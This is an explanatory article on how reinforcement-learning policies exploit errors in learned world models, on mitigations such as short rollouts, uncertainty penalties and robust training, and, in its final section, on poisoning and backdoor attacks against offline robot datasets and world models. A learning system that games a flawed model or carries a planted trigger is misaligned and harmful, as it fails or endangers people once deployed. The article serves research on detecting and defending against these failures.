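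A pair of models cannot produce a reversal if one of them is trivial or if the two are equivalent. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value, so there is no order to reverse. Two models are *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order, even if their numbers differ. The main theorem is that every other pair is exploitable if the set of policies contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. The set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state meets this condition. The set of nearly deterministic policies also meets it, as does the set of near-optimal policies, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

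The proof uses the gradient of each value function, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the value fastest. Suppose the arm's policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for descending fast and one for gripping firmly. The real value rises by 1 per unit increase in the probability of a fast descent and by 2 per unit increase in the probability of a firm grip. In the model, these rates are swapped. Raising either probability therefore increases both the real value and the model's value. But if training raises the probability of a fast descent by 0.01 and lowers that of a firm grip by 0.01, the model predicts a gain of 0.01, while the real value falls by 0.01. The policies before and after this change form an exploiting pair.

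Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions, including opposite ones. The region contains no such change only if the gradients point the same way at every policy in it. Because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, gradients that point the same way throughout a small region do so everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent.

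The definition copies an earlier one for *reward hacking*, in which the reward function is wrong instead of the world model. The two problems differ when a developer has only a finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, every finite list has an imperfect but useful reward function that never reverses the true ranking of its policies. The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a world model with this property. A particular model may still rank a given list correctly, but that doesn't guarantee it will correctly rank the policies that training could reach from there.

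### How far ahead a model is safe to use

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calls a pair *ε-exploitable* only if each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

In the formula, δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions. The error for one state and action is the largest difference between the probability the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability. If a part slips 3% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the error there is 0.01.

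For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore makes the horizon only about nine times as long.

| Worst error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 10.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 32 steps |
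| 0.00001 | 317 steps | 101 steps |

The factory arm earns at most 1 per trip, so its values can't differ by more than 1, and a tolerance of 1 would permit any reversal. A tolerance of 0.1, or ten percentage points of success, is more useful. At γ = 0.99 the arm's effective horizon is 100 steps, so to meet that tolerance, the worst error could be no more than about one in 100,000.

The formula comes from a bound on how far one policy's value can differ between two models. With h for the effective horizon, the difference is at most

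B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal larger than ε can occur only if the errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible if each is at most ε. The safe horizon is the h at which B equals ε. For instance, at h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

No better formula based on δ alone is possible. Suppose the arm earns 1 at every step for holding a part and can use either of two grips. One grip never slips, and the other drops the part for good with probability δ at each step. If the model swaps the two grips' drop probabilities, both of its errors equal B exactly, and any horizon longer than H allows a reversal larger than ε.

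Most real errors are not arranged in the worst possible way. In the paper's two examples, with three states and an effective horizon of ten steps, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52. Beyond the safe horizon, the guarantee no longer holds, but there may still be no large reversal.

The theory covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply to a real arm, whose positions are continuous. Its measure of error also ignores distance. If the part will land at exactly one spot and the model predicts a spot a hundredth of a millimetre away, δ is 1, the worst possible value, even though the mistake is harmless. Because δ is the worst error anywhere, one badly predicted state that the arm never visits can shorten the safe horizon to almost zero.

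The theorem proves that a reversal exists, so a slightly wrong model cannot be safe against every possible search. It does not show how likely an optimiser is to find a reversal or how much damage one would do. The damage from an actual search has to be measured by experiment, and it varies widely in the results of Tian and colleagues.

### Training robots inside generated video

Since 2025, many researchers have used video generators as world models. The generator receives a camera image and a robot's commands and generates the images that should follow. Developers can then improve a policy by reinforcement learning on the generated video, using another network to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

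*WoVR* (2026) describes how generated video may look plausible while its physics is wrong, so an attempt that would fail in reality appears to succeed and earns a reward. Training then reinforces the actions that produce the false success. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports the same risk and scores each generated rollout for how likely it is to be a hallucination. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that continued training can gradually raise a policy's score in the model while lowering its success on the real robot, although the policies in its own experiments often still worked well in reality.

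Training in a video world model can improve a robot's policy when hallucination is controlled. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that such training raised average success on six real-robot tasks by 16.7% over policies that had only copied demonstrations. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, success rose from 30% to 75%, which is a substantial gain but still far below the reliability a factory needs.

### How realistic pictures hide wrong consequences

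A video model can get nearly every pixel right and still be wrong about the result of an action. In a camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, the gap between a gripper's finger and the part it has just missed might cover 50 pixels, or 0.016% of the picture. Those pixels count for little in training that rewards accurate images, though the gap determines whether the gripper will lift the part. The result also depends on weight and friction, which don't appear in the image.

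The choice of training videos can make this worse. If most of them show successful demonstrations, the object almost always rises after the gripper closes, and the model may generate a rising object even when the gripper misses. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Compared with outcomes in a conventional simulator, the success rates estimated by these models were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, versus 7.1 for a model trained to follow the robot's actions more closely.

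Self-driving cars face the same difficulty, since the most important object may be out of view. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The car's ordinary behaviour was dangerous once its model of its surroundings was wrong, so the harm did not depend on a search for errors to exploit.

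### How well test scores in video match real trials

Several video models rank robot policies much as real trials do. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside its model and closely reproduced their order on RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. The agreement improved with more trials, and the whole test took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. That model received each policy's sequence of commands along with the first image, so the test didn't show how the policies would react to generated images.

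The correlation of 0.983 is uncertain because it is based on only six policies, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The correlation also depends heavily on the world model. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six world models tested on the same five policies, again with a conventional simulator as the reference.

Ranking is also easier when the policies differ widely. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the correct order, but their success rates in the reference simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. Its estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing policies that succeed 30% and 80% of the time, but it is larger than the entire 2% failure rate of a policy that succeeds 98% of the time.

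A learned model can score policies too high or too low, so a developer can't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its model than on real robots across four tasks. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality. But a reference model in *PrimeSim*'s comparison scored the three best policies 12 to 18 points too low, which would make it a poor guide for picking the best one.

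Success rates also leave out how a policy fails. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a test model should preserve the ranking, the predicted successes and the risks seen in reality. A model could correctly predict that an arm drops 2% of its parts and still miss the few drops that happen above a technician's hand.

All these comparisons involve robots that handle objects. In driving, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a hybrid that generates camera images with a learned model and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. An error in the images can still cause the driving policy to brake or steer wrongly, but the generator can't make a simulated car pass through a barrier.

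### When one model both trains and tests the policy

A policy trained in a world model needs to be tested outside it. Suppose a robot arm's world model wrongly predicts that shiny parts never slip. The policy then learns to swing them at full speed, and a test in the same model shows no drops. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a drop support a failure rate below 0.1%, but only for the simulated arm. More trials in the same model would not reveal the error.

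Good agreement on earlier policies doesn't remove this blind spot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that agreement depends on the policies tested, and that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. A policy optimised in the model is especially likely to do both. RoboWorld's match with the real ranking of eight policies is therefore much weaker evidence about a policy trained inside RoboWorld than about those eight.

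A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. If each model wrongly passes 5% of bad policies and their errors are independent, both will pass only 0.25% of them. If both were trained on a log with no examples of shiny parts slipping, that share could stay close to 5%. Wang and colleagues warn of such common failures in systems where one network supplies both the policy and the evaluation, and they say a test's value depends on how independent the evaluator is. A separate judge that scores the generated video doesn't help here either, because it will count a success if the video shows the part in its slot.

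Real trials provide that independence, and a few are enough to reveal severe exploitation. If a model predicts 98% success but the policy actually succeeds half the time, the policy has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in nine or more of ten real trials. A smaller gap takes many more trials to detect. If the real rate is 95%, a laboratory needs more than 200 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

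## Limiting the damage from a wrong world model

A few real trials can reveal that a policy has exploited its world model, but by then the training has been wasted and the trials may have done damage. Developers therefore try to prevent exploitation during training.

### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest precaution is to use the model only for short predictions. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), in which the agent picks a real state from its records, acts inside the model for a few steps, and adds the imagined transitions to its training data. For the factory arm, this would replace imagined 60-step trips with many five-step fragments, some starting above the bin and others with a part halfway to the line. At the fastest error growth in the previous section's example, the predicted position would be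 off by 0.6 mm after five steps, compared with 30 cm after 60. The agent uses a value estimate to account for rewards after each fragment ends.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on how far the real return can fall below the return in the model. With full-length rollouts, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1 per step, a model error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198. No policy can earn more than 100, so this guarantees nothing. For rollouts of k steps, one version of their bound simplifies to

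2 · r_max · [γᵏ · ε_π/(1−γ)² + k · ε_m/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error in the situations the new policy reaches. Longer rollouts shrink the first part of the bound, because more of the training data reflects the new policy, but enlarge the second. Adding a step improves the bound only while γᵏ · ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. At an error of 0.10 or more, the bound is best when the model isn't used at all.

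In experiments on simulated robots, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On the four-legged Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard actor-critic algorithm did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, it worked best when the rollouts grew from one step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Across the tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation of its errors would lead to overestimates. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations often train on 5 to 20 imagined transitions for every real one once the model is good enough.

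These agents kept collecting real data, so the model improved in the states the policy visited. With a fixed log, even the first imagined step can be badly wrong if the log has no examples of the action. Learning from a fixed log therefore requires both short rollouts and a way to detect where the model is unreliable.

### Disagreement between models

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained to predict the same quantity. Each network starts from different random weights and learns from a different random resample of the log. Their predictions usually converge where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so disagreement is a sign that the networks had little relevant data to learn from.

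Uncertainty can also come from real randomness. Suppose three networks predict how far a part will slip in the gripper. Their mean predictions are 2, 4 and 6 mm, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The variance within each prediction is 1 mm², which is noise that more data would not remove. The variance between the three means is 2.7 mm², which more data should reduce. If all three had predicted a mean of 4 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the total variance would be about the same, but all of it would come from noise.

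Several methods turn this into a warning signal. One, described in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), compares the largest distance between any two networks' predictions, here 4 mm, with a threshold. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original version of MOPO, a method described below, instead used the largest amount of noise that any network predicted. That signal can penalise an action whose outcome is random but well understood.

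Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make. For example, they may all be wrong about shiny parts if none slipped in the log. Wrong labels or a cause that the sensors don't record can also mislead all of them. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat disagreement as a good indicator of model error only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the real behaviour. They also note that researchers have barely studied such indicators for models that predict compressed images.

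Undetected errors matter out of proportion to their number when an optimiser is used. In the previous section's example, a planner found 70 motions that looked successful, of which 50 would fail. If the planner discards 45 of those 50 because the ensemble's models disagree about them, and also discards two of the 20 good ones, the failure rate among the remaining motions falls from 71% to 22%. But the models wrongly agree that the five remaining bad motions will succeed.

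### Subtracting a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy inside the model with a reduced reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy may move beyond the states and actions that the log covers well if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

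The method's guarantee rests on the fact that, for any policy, the return in the model minus the real return equals γ times the accumulated difference between the value of the next states the model predicts and the value of those that would really follow. If λ · u is always at least as large as γ times that difference, the penalised return never exceeds the real return, so maximising it maximises a lower bound on real performance.

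The λ required for this can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so λ has to be 99 if nothing more is known about the values. A model error of one percentage point would then lead to a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the whole reward. In practice, developers choose a smaller λ and estimate u with rules of thumb, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

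Suppose the arm's planner compares three ways of moving a part. It predicts a success rate of 95% for the fast swing, 91% for the brisk move and 85% for the slow one. The fast swing is mostly unfamiliar, with an accumulated u of 0.30, compared with 0.08 for the brisk move and 0.02 for the slow one. Their real success rates are 70%, 88% and 85%, respectively.

| λ | Fast, penalised | Brisk, penalised | Slow, penalised | Choice | Real success |
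|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | fast | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | fast | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 | brisk | 88% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.81 | slow | 85% |

The planner chooses the fast swing for any λ below 0.18, the brisk move between 0.18 and 1, and the slow move above 1. The developer can't see the last column without running the arm, so choosing λ is hard for the same reasons as choosing any other setting from old records. The penalty also depends on the warning signal. If the networks wrongly agreed about the fast swing and u were 0.03 instead of 0.30, the planner would choose the fast swing for every λ up to 10.

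### Ending the episode, or lowering the values

A stricter approach forbids unfamiliar states and actions altogether. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown combination, the imagined episode moves to a state called HALT and stays there, and the policy receives a penalty at every step. In theory, a combination counts as known only if the developer can guarantee that the model's error there is below a set limit. In practice, MOReL uses the disagreement threshold.

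Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this altered model is, up to a small error, a lower bound on its real return. Their bound on how much return MOReL loses compared with the best policy depends largely on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown situation. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this part of the bound is 109 if that happens after 60 steps and 1.3 if it happens after 500. MOReL achieved the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with five for the strongest earlier method.

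Yu, Thomas and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while a hard stop does not. A hard stop might keep the arm from using a slightly unusual wrist angle that leads to an excellent grasp, but a soft penalty might let it make a short, uncertain movement near a technician if that saved enough time.

The penalty after a stop also affects what the policy learns. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the rollout and gives zero reward from then on. If the arm loses a little reward for every second a trip takes, stopping may score better than finishing a slow trip, and the policy could learn to seek out unknown states. A hard stop also has a safety drawback, because the policy never practises what to do after entering unknown territory,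 and a real disturbance could put the arm in a state it hasn't trained for.

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) avoid estimating uncertainty because they found such estimates inaccurate enough to hurt performance in some settings. COMBO trains the value network on both the log and short imagined rollouts. Like CQL, it lowers the values of actions that the log doesn't support, but it does so for states and actions in the rollouts. COMBO can't distinguish a harmless new action from a dangerous one, so it may reject improvements that the model predicts correctly.

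### When a perfect model makes things worse

If model error were the only problem, these methods should work best with a perfect model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same, including the short rollouts. With no model error, the uncertainty penalties became zero.

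Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine logs. For four of the nine logs, the table compares MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty, with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. An expert scores about 100.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
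| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues attribute the collapse to the states where short rollouts end. Suppose the arm's rollouts start from states in the log and last five steps. Some states can be reached only on the fifth step, whatever the policy. Such an *edge-of-reach* state appears in the training data only as the last "next state" of a rollout. Its value is used in the target for the step before, but training never corrects that value because no rollout continues from the state. An overestimate there spreads back to earlier states, as it does from untried actions in a fixed log, and the policy learns to head for the overestimated state.

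The rewards support this explanation. In one task, estimated values grew so large that model exploitation could have caused them only if imagined rewards had reached around 100 million per step, but they stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple two-dimensional task that used the true dynamics, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states seen in training, completely solved the problem.

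The older penalties probably worked partly by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each target. Their estimates differ most for states whose values the networks never update, so using the lowest one reduces the values of edge-of-reach states, even with a perfect model.

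Model error still matters. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks, and they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where models are less accurate. A factory arm whose fingers touch parts of many shapes would probably need both.

The benchmark scores also suggest that a world model isn't always worth using. Averaged over the 12 logs for which Sims and colleagues list results with learned models, COMBO scores 67, MOPO 70, RAVL 77 and MOBILE 80. EDAC, which takes the lowest of several value estimates but uses no world model, scores 76.

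### Stopping as information is lost

Longer rollouts would leave fewer edge-of-reach states but accumulate more model error. A fixed length is a crude compromise because the arm's model may be accurate for 50 steps of free motion but only three steps of contact. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adjusted rollout length to the model's uncertainty. Infoprop, a later method that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, also tracks how small errors build up.

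MBPO picks one network from the ensemble at random for each step, so differences between the networks' predictions add randomness to the model's rollouts. If two networks predict slips of 4 and 6 mm, each with a variance of 1 mm², the combined predictions have a variance of 2 mm². Infoprop treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and combines them, which in this example gives a slip of 5 mm with a variance of 1 mm². In a test on a simple random process, Infoprop's rollouts closely matched the real spread of outcomes, while the usual rollouts greatly exaggerated it.

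Infoprop then estimates how much information about the real outcome each prediction loses because the networks disagree. It ends a rollout if the uncertainty at any one step is too high, or if the total loss along the rollout exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, a rollout could last 50 steps if each step of free motion lost 0.02, but only five if each step in contact with a part lost 0.2.

Frauenknecht and colleagues report a test on the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot. The robot collected data while racing, a laptop added it to the existing set, and a computing cluster retrained the model and ran many imagined rollouts in parallel. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a physics-based model. This is strong evidence that careful rollouts reduce the number of real trials needed, but the robot could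 keep driving to collect whatever data the model lacked. An agent limited to a fixed log can't do this, so the region where its model is reliable can't grow. Infoprop also assumes that the networks' errors are unbiased within that region, so it doesn't detect a mistake they all share.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

All the methods above avoid situations where a model is inaccurate. RENEW, from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to correct the inaccuracies without new demonstrations. A person watches two clips generated by the model and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives the chosen clip a higher likelihood than the other.

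People comparing clips from the world model have to be asked which clip looks more realistic. Suppose one clip shows an agent reaching its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and the other shows it walking around the wall in seven. Someone asked which agent did better might choose the first clip, which would reward the model's mistake, while someone asked which clip looks real would choose the second.

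Each comparison conveys little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy that 1,000 ordinary transitions gave. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and selects clips that begin where an ensemble disagrees most. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes, using 1,600 comparisons for each:

| Maze size | Transitions predicted correctly before repair | After repair with random clips | After repair with RENEW |
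|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons of randomly chosen clips made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

These results come from small simulated tasks, and a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than a person, made the comparisons. The repair tests measured prediction error and uncertainty, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model performed better. People can easily spot a part passing through a wall, but they would probably miss friction that is 10% too high. RENEW also chooses its clips by ensemble disagreement, so it will seldom select one that shows an error the whole ensemble shares.

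### Preparing for the worst of several worlds

Another approach is to accept that the true model is unknown and train a policy that works in many possible ones. A *robust Markov decision process* specifies a set of models and seeks the policy with the best worst-case return:

maximise over policies π the minimum over models M in the set of J(π, M)

J(π, M) is the return of policy π in model M. Suppose the arm can move at three speeds, and oil on the parts affects how firmly it can grip them. The table shows how many parts the arm would place per hour.

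| Parts | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 392 | 582 | 760 |
| Slightly oily | 392 | 570 | 480 |
| Very oily | 388 | 300 | 80 |

If the set contains only dry parts, the robust choice is the fast speed. Adding slightly oily parts changes the choice to medium, whose worst result is 570 parts an hour, and adding very oily parts changes it to slow. Suppose the factory's parts are in fact slightly oily. The smallest set omits that condition, so the arm runs fast, placing 480 parts an hour and dropping many others. With the middle set, it runs at medium speed and places 570. The largest set also includes very oily parts, which never occur in this factory, so the arm runs slowly and places only 392.

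Many robust methods also choose the worst case separately at every step to keep the computation manageable. The imagined part may then be slippery during the swing and sticky when the gripper opens, a combination no real part has. Planning for such impossible cases makes the policy even more conservative.

The set of models can also come from the log. Sims and colleagues mention RAMBO, a method by Rigter and others that trains the policy against a model, which is itself trained to make the policy do badly while still fitting the recorded data. On a medium-quality HalfCheetah log, RAMBO scored 77.9 and MOPO scored 73.0. On Walker2d's medium-expert log, RAMBO scored 56.7 and MOPO scored 112.9.

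*Domain randomisation* trains the policy across many simulators with randomly varied properties, such as friction, mass, lighting and sensor delay. It usually maximises the average return across these simulators rather than the worst return. If the three kinds of parts are equally common in training, medium speed has the highest average, at 484 parts an hour. If 90% of the simulated parts are dry, 9% slightly oily and 1% very oily, fast speed has the highest average, at 728, although it would drop almost every very oily part. The developer's choice of how often each condition appears therefore matters as much as the range of conditions.

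Frauenknecht and colleagues write that it is usually tedious to find settings that make a policy robust enough for real hardware but not too cautious. They see learned models as an alternative because the randomness in the models' predictions comes from data on the real machine. But varying the friction in a simulator won't prepare a policy for a worn joint if the simulator doesn't model joint wear. Similarly, a learned model won't vary a condition that never changed in its data.

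### Predicting harm inside the model

A world model can predict safety costs as well as rewards, which lets an agent reject a dangerous plan before trying it. As in learning from a log, an underestimated cost is as harmful as an overestimated reward, so a cautious method adds the penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

cautious cost = predicted cost + κ · u(s, a)

Suppose the cost limit is 1.0. A fast plan has a predicted cost of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and a slow plan has a predicted cost of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With κ = 0, both plans are within the limit and the agent picks the fast one. With κ = 1, the agent adds each plan's uncertainty to its predicted cost, which gives 1.2 for the fast plan and 0.5 for the slow one, so only the slow plan is within the limit.

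In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues list two methods of this kind, CAP and SafeDreamer. CAP, short for conservative and adaptive penalty, raises κ when the costs observed in real episodes exceed the limit and lowers it when they stay below. Developers don't have to guess κ in advance, but they do have to run real episodes, some of which may cause harm. CAP also adjusts κ slowly when harm is rare. At 600 trips an hour, an arm right at a limit of one contact per 10,000 trips would touch someone about once every 17 hours, which gives CAP little data to work with. A developer with only a fixed log can't adjust κ this way.

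SafeDreamer uses a model that compresses camera images and predicts safety violations as well as rewards. It chooses actions using both predictions. Wang and colleagues warn that compression can discard information about hazards. A model that has learned to predict reward may represent two situations identically even though they differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. The arm's model might keep the positions of the parts but omit a technician's sleeve at the edge of the picture.

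Rare accidents are the hardest to predict. With only ten contacts in the arm's two-year log, every network in an ensemble may predict zero cost everywhere. Then u is also close to zero, and even a large κ adds almost nothing. If designers can describe the hazard, it is better to calculate the cost from predicted positions, for example by assigning a cost whenever the gripper comes within 20 centimetres of a person. The log then needs no examples of contact, though the model must still predict correctly where the gripper and the person will be.

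## Tampering with training data and world models

The gaps and errors described so far arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant them. Training on logged data or in a learned world model makes this easier. A log may combine records from many operators, contractors and public datasets, and anyone who can edit those records can influence the policy. Without live trials, the agent cannot discover during training that a planted action is bad. A world model can spread the damage, because every policy trained in it may learn from the same planted error.

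### What the attacker can change

Every study of tampering assumes a particular kind of access. For the factory arm, the main kinds might look like this:

| The attacker can change | Who might have this access |
|---|---|
| Rewards in the log | a contractor who marks which placements succeeded |
| Some of the stored transitions | someone with a password to the server |
| Whole trips, during recording | an operator who steers badly on purpose |
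| The camera's view, during use | a visitor who puts a sticker on the bin |
| The world model itself | the supplier of a ready-made model |

The percentage of altered data is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of access the attacker had. Editing one stored transition changes the record of a tenth of a second of the robot arm's work, and the false record may not match those around it. A hostile operator can corrupt a whole trip of about 60 transitions, and these are consistent with each other because the arm really made those movements.

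An attacker who can change only rewards is still dangerous. In 2019, Ma and others worked out when such changes make a model-based learner adopt a policy the attacker chose, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of world-model safety. The recorded states and actions stayed intact, so a world model trained on them would still predict movements correctly. The study covered only simple linear control problems and small problems with values stored in tables.

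Suppose the arm's log has 800 slow descents, of which 95% succeeded, and 200 fast ones, of which 85% succeeded. If an attacker relabels 21 of the 30 failed fast descents as successes, fast descents appear to succeed 95.5% of the time. A learner that compares averages will then choose the fast descent, although the attacker relabeled only 2.1% of all descents.

### Poisoning and backdoors

The simplest kind of poisoning makes the policy worse everywhere. An ordinary acceptance test will usually reveal this, and the developer loses some time and money. A *backdoor* leaves the policy working normally until the input contains a *trigger*, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and the policy then takes a harmful action. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) points out that backdoors are therefore much harder to detect than poisoning that changes behaviour indiscriminately.

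Even thousands of trials without a failure provide no evidence about how the arm reacts to a trigger that never appeared in them. But the attacker needs access to the training data, and also to the machine's surroundings or sensors to present the trigger.

### Backdoors in robot datasets

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in public datasets for three simulated robots and a simulated car. They replaced 10% of the transitions with false ones that paired a trigger with a bad action and a high reward, then trained policies with nine offline algorithms. When the trigger was absent, these policies performed on average 3.4% worse than policies trained on clean data. A developer with no clean version of the data to compare against would be unlikely to notice the difference.

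When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, average performance fell by 47% in the driving task and by 54% to 65% in the robot tasks, where an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The same triggers had only minor effects on policies trained on clean data, so the backdoor caused most of the loss.

Gong and colleagues also tried to remove and detect the backdoors. Further training on clean data, for a tenth as long as the original training, improved performance under the trigger by at most 8% in any task. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual activity inside the trained network, missed most poisoned records on average, although one found every poisoned record in the driving data when CQL had trained the policy. A third method, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network, succeeded for two of 36 policies.

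A newer attack needed less data. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, altered 5% of the transitions, choosing those with the most influence on the value estimates. The table compares the two attacks on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, with policies trained by CQL:

| Trigger | Return with BAFFLE, 10% altered | Return with CS-GBA, 5% altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |
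| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |

The robot apparently recovers if it has 20 steps between triggers but not if it has only 10. When Zhao and colleagues altered 10% of the data instead of 5%, the return without a trigger fell to 2,382. A tester might well notice that loss, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to alter less data.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. For BAFFLE with a trigger every ten steps, Gong and colleagues had reported a return of 2,297 with the same algorithm and robot, far above the 1,336 in the table. The trigger in the robot tasks was a particular set of sensor readings, so on a real robot an attacker would have to tamper with the sensors or find a way to make the robot move so that it produced those readings.

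### Whether pessimism helps

Pessimistic methods rate actions lower when the log has few examples of them, which should make the learner less likely to choose planted actions. In the example of the two descents, suppose the learner subtracts 1/√n from the success rate of an action with n records. The attacker then has to relabel 28 failed fast descents instead of 21, which is only slightly harder. An attacker who can add false records also shrinks the penalty by increasing n.

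The experiments support this. Under BAFFLE's 20-step trigger, policies trained with CQL lost 49.5% of their performance on average, and those trained with behaviour cloning lost 59.9%. CQL also withstood careless tampering fairly well. When Zhao and colleagues altered a random 5% of the Walker2d data, CQL's return was still 2,972 with a trigger every ten steps.

The main attack did far more damage, partly because its harmful actions were close to recorded ones, which gave CQL little basis for lowering their estimated values. IQL and BCQ also stay close to the logged data, and their returns fell by about 90% and 82%. An attacker who writes the data can include harmful actions in it, so a pessimistic method may not penalize them as unfamiliar. Pessimism can make an attack harder, but developers cannot rely on it for protection.

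### Attacks on world models

Most of the attacks on world models that Wang and colleagues describe date from 2026. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the attacker adds a rider to the opening frames of a driving video but leaves the later frames unchanged, so the rider vanishes. A model trained on such clips learns to leave visible riders out of its predictions. The researchers then trained a driving policy on top of the model, and the policy planned paths that did not avoid the rider, even though its action labels were correct. They did not test the planned paths in a car.

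A supplier could build the fault into the model directly. *TrojanWorld* (2026) alters a world model's weights and leaves the policy or planner that uses it unchanged. In simulation, a trigger in the scene steered the agent towards an action the attacker chose. The attack's effect after the trigger disappeared depended on whether the model carried a running memory from step to step or looked only at a fixed number of recent observations.

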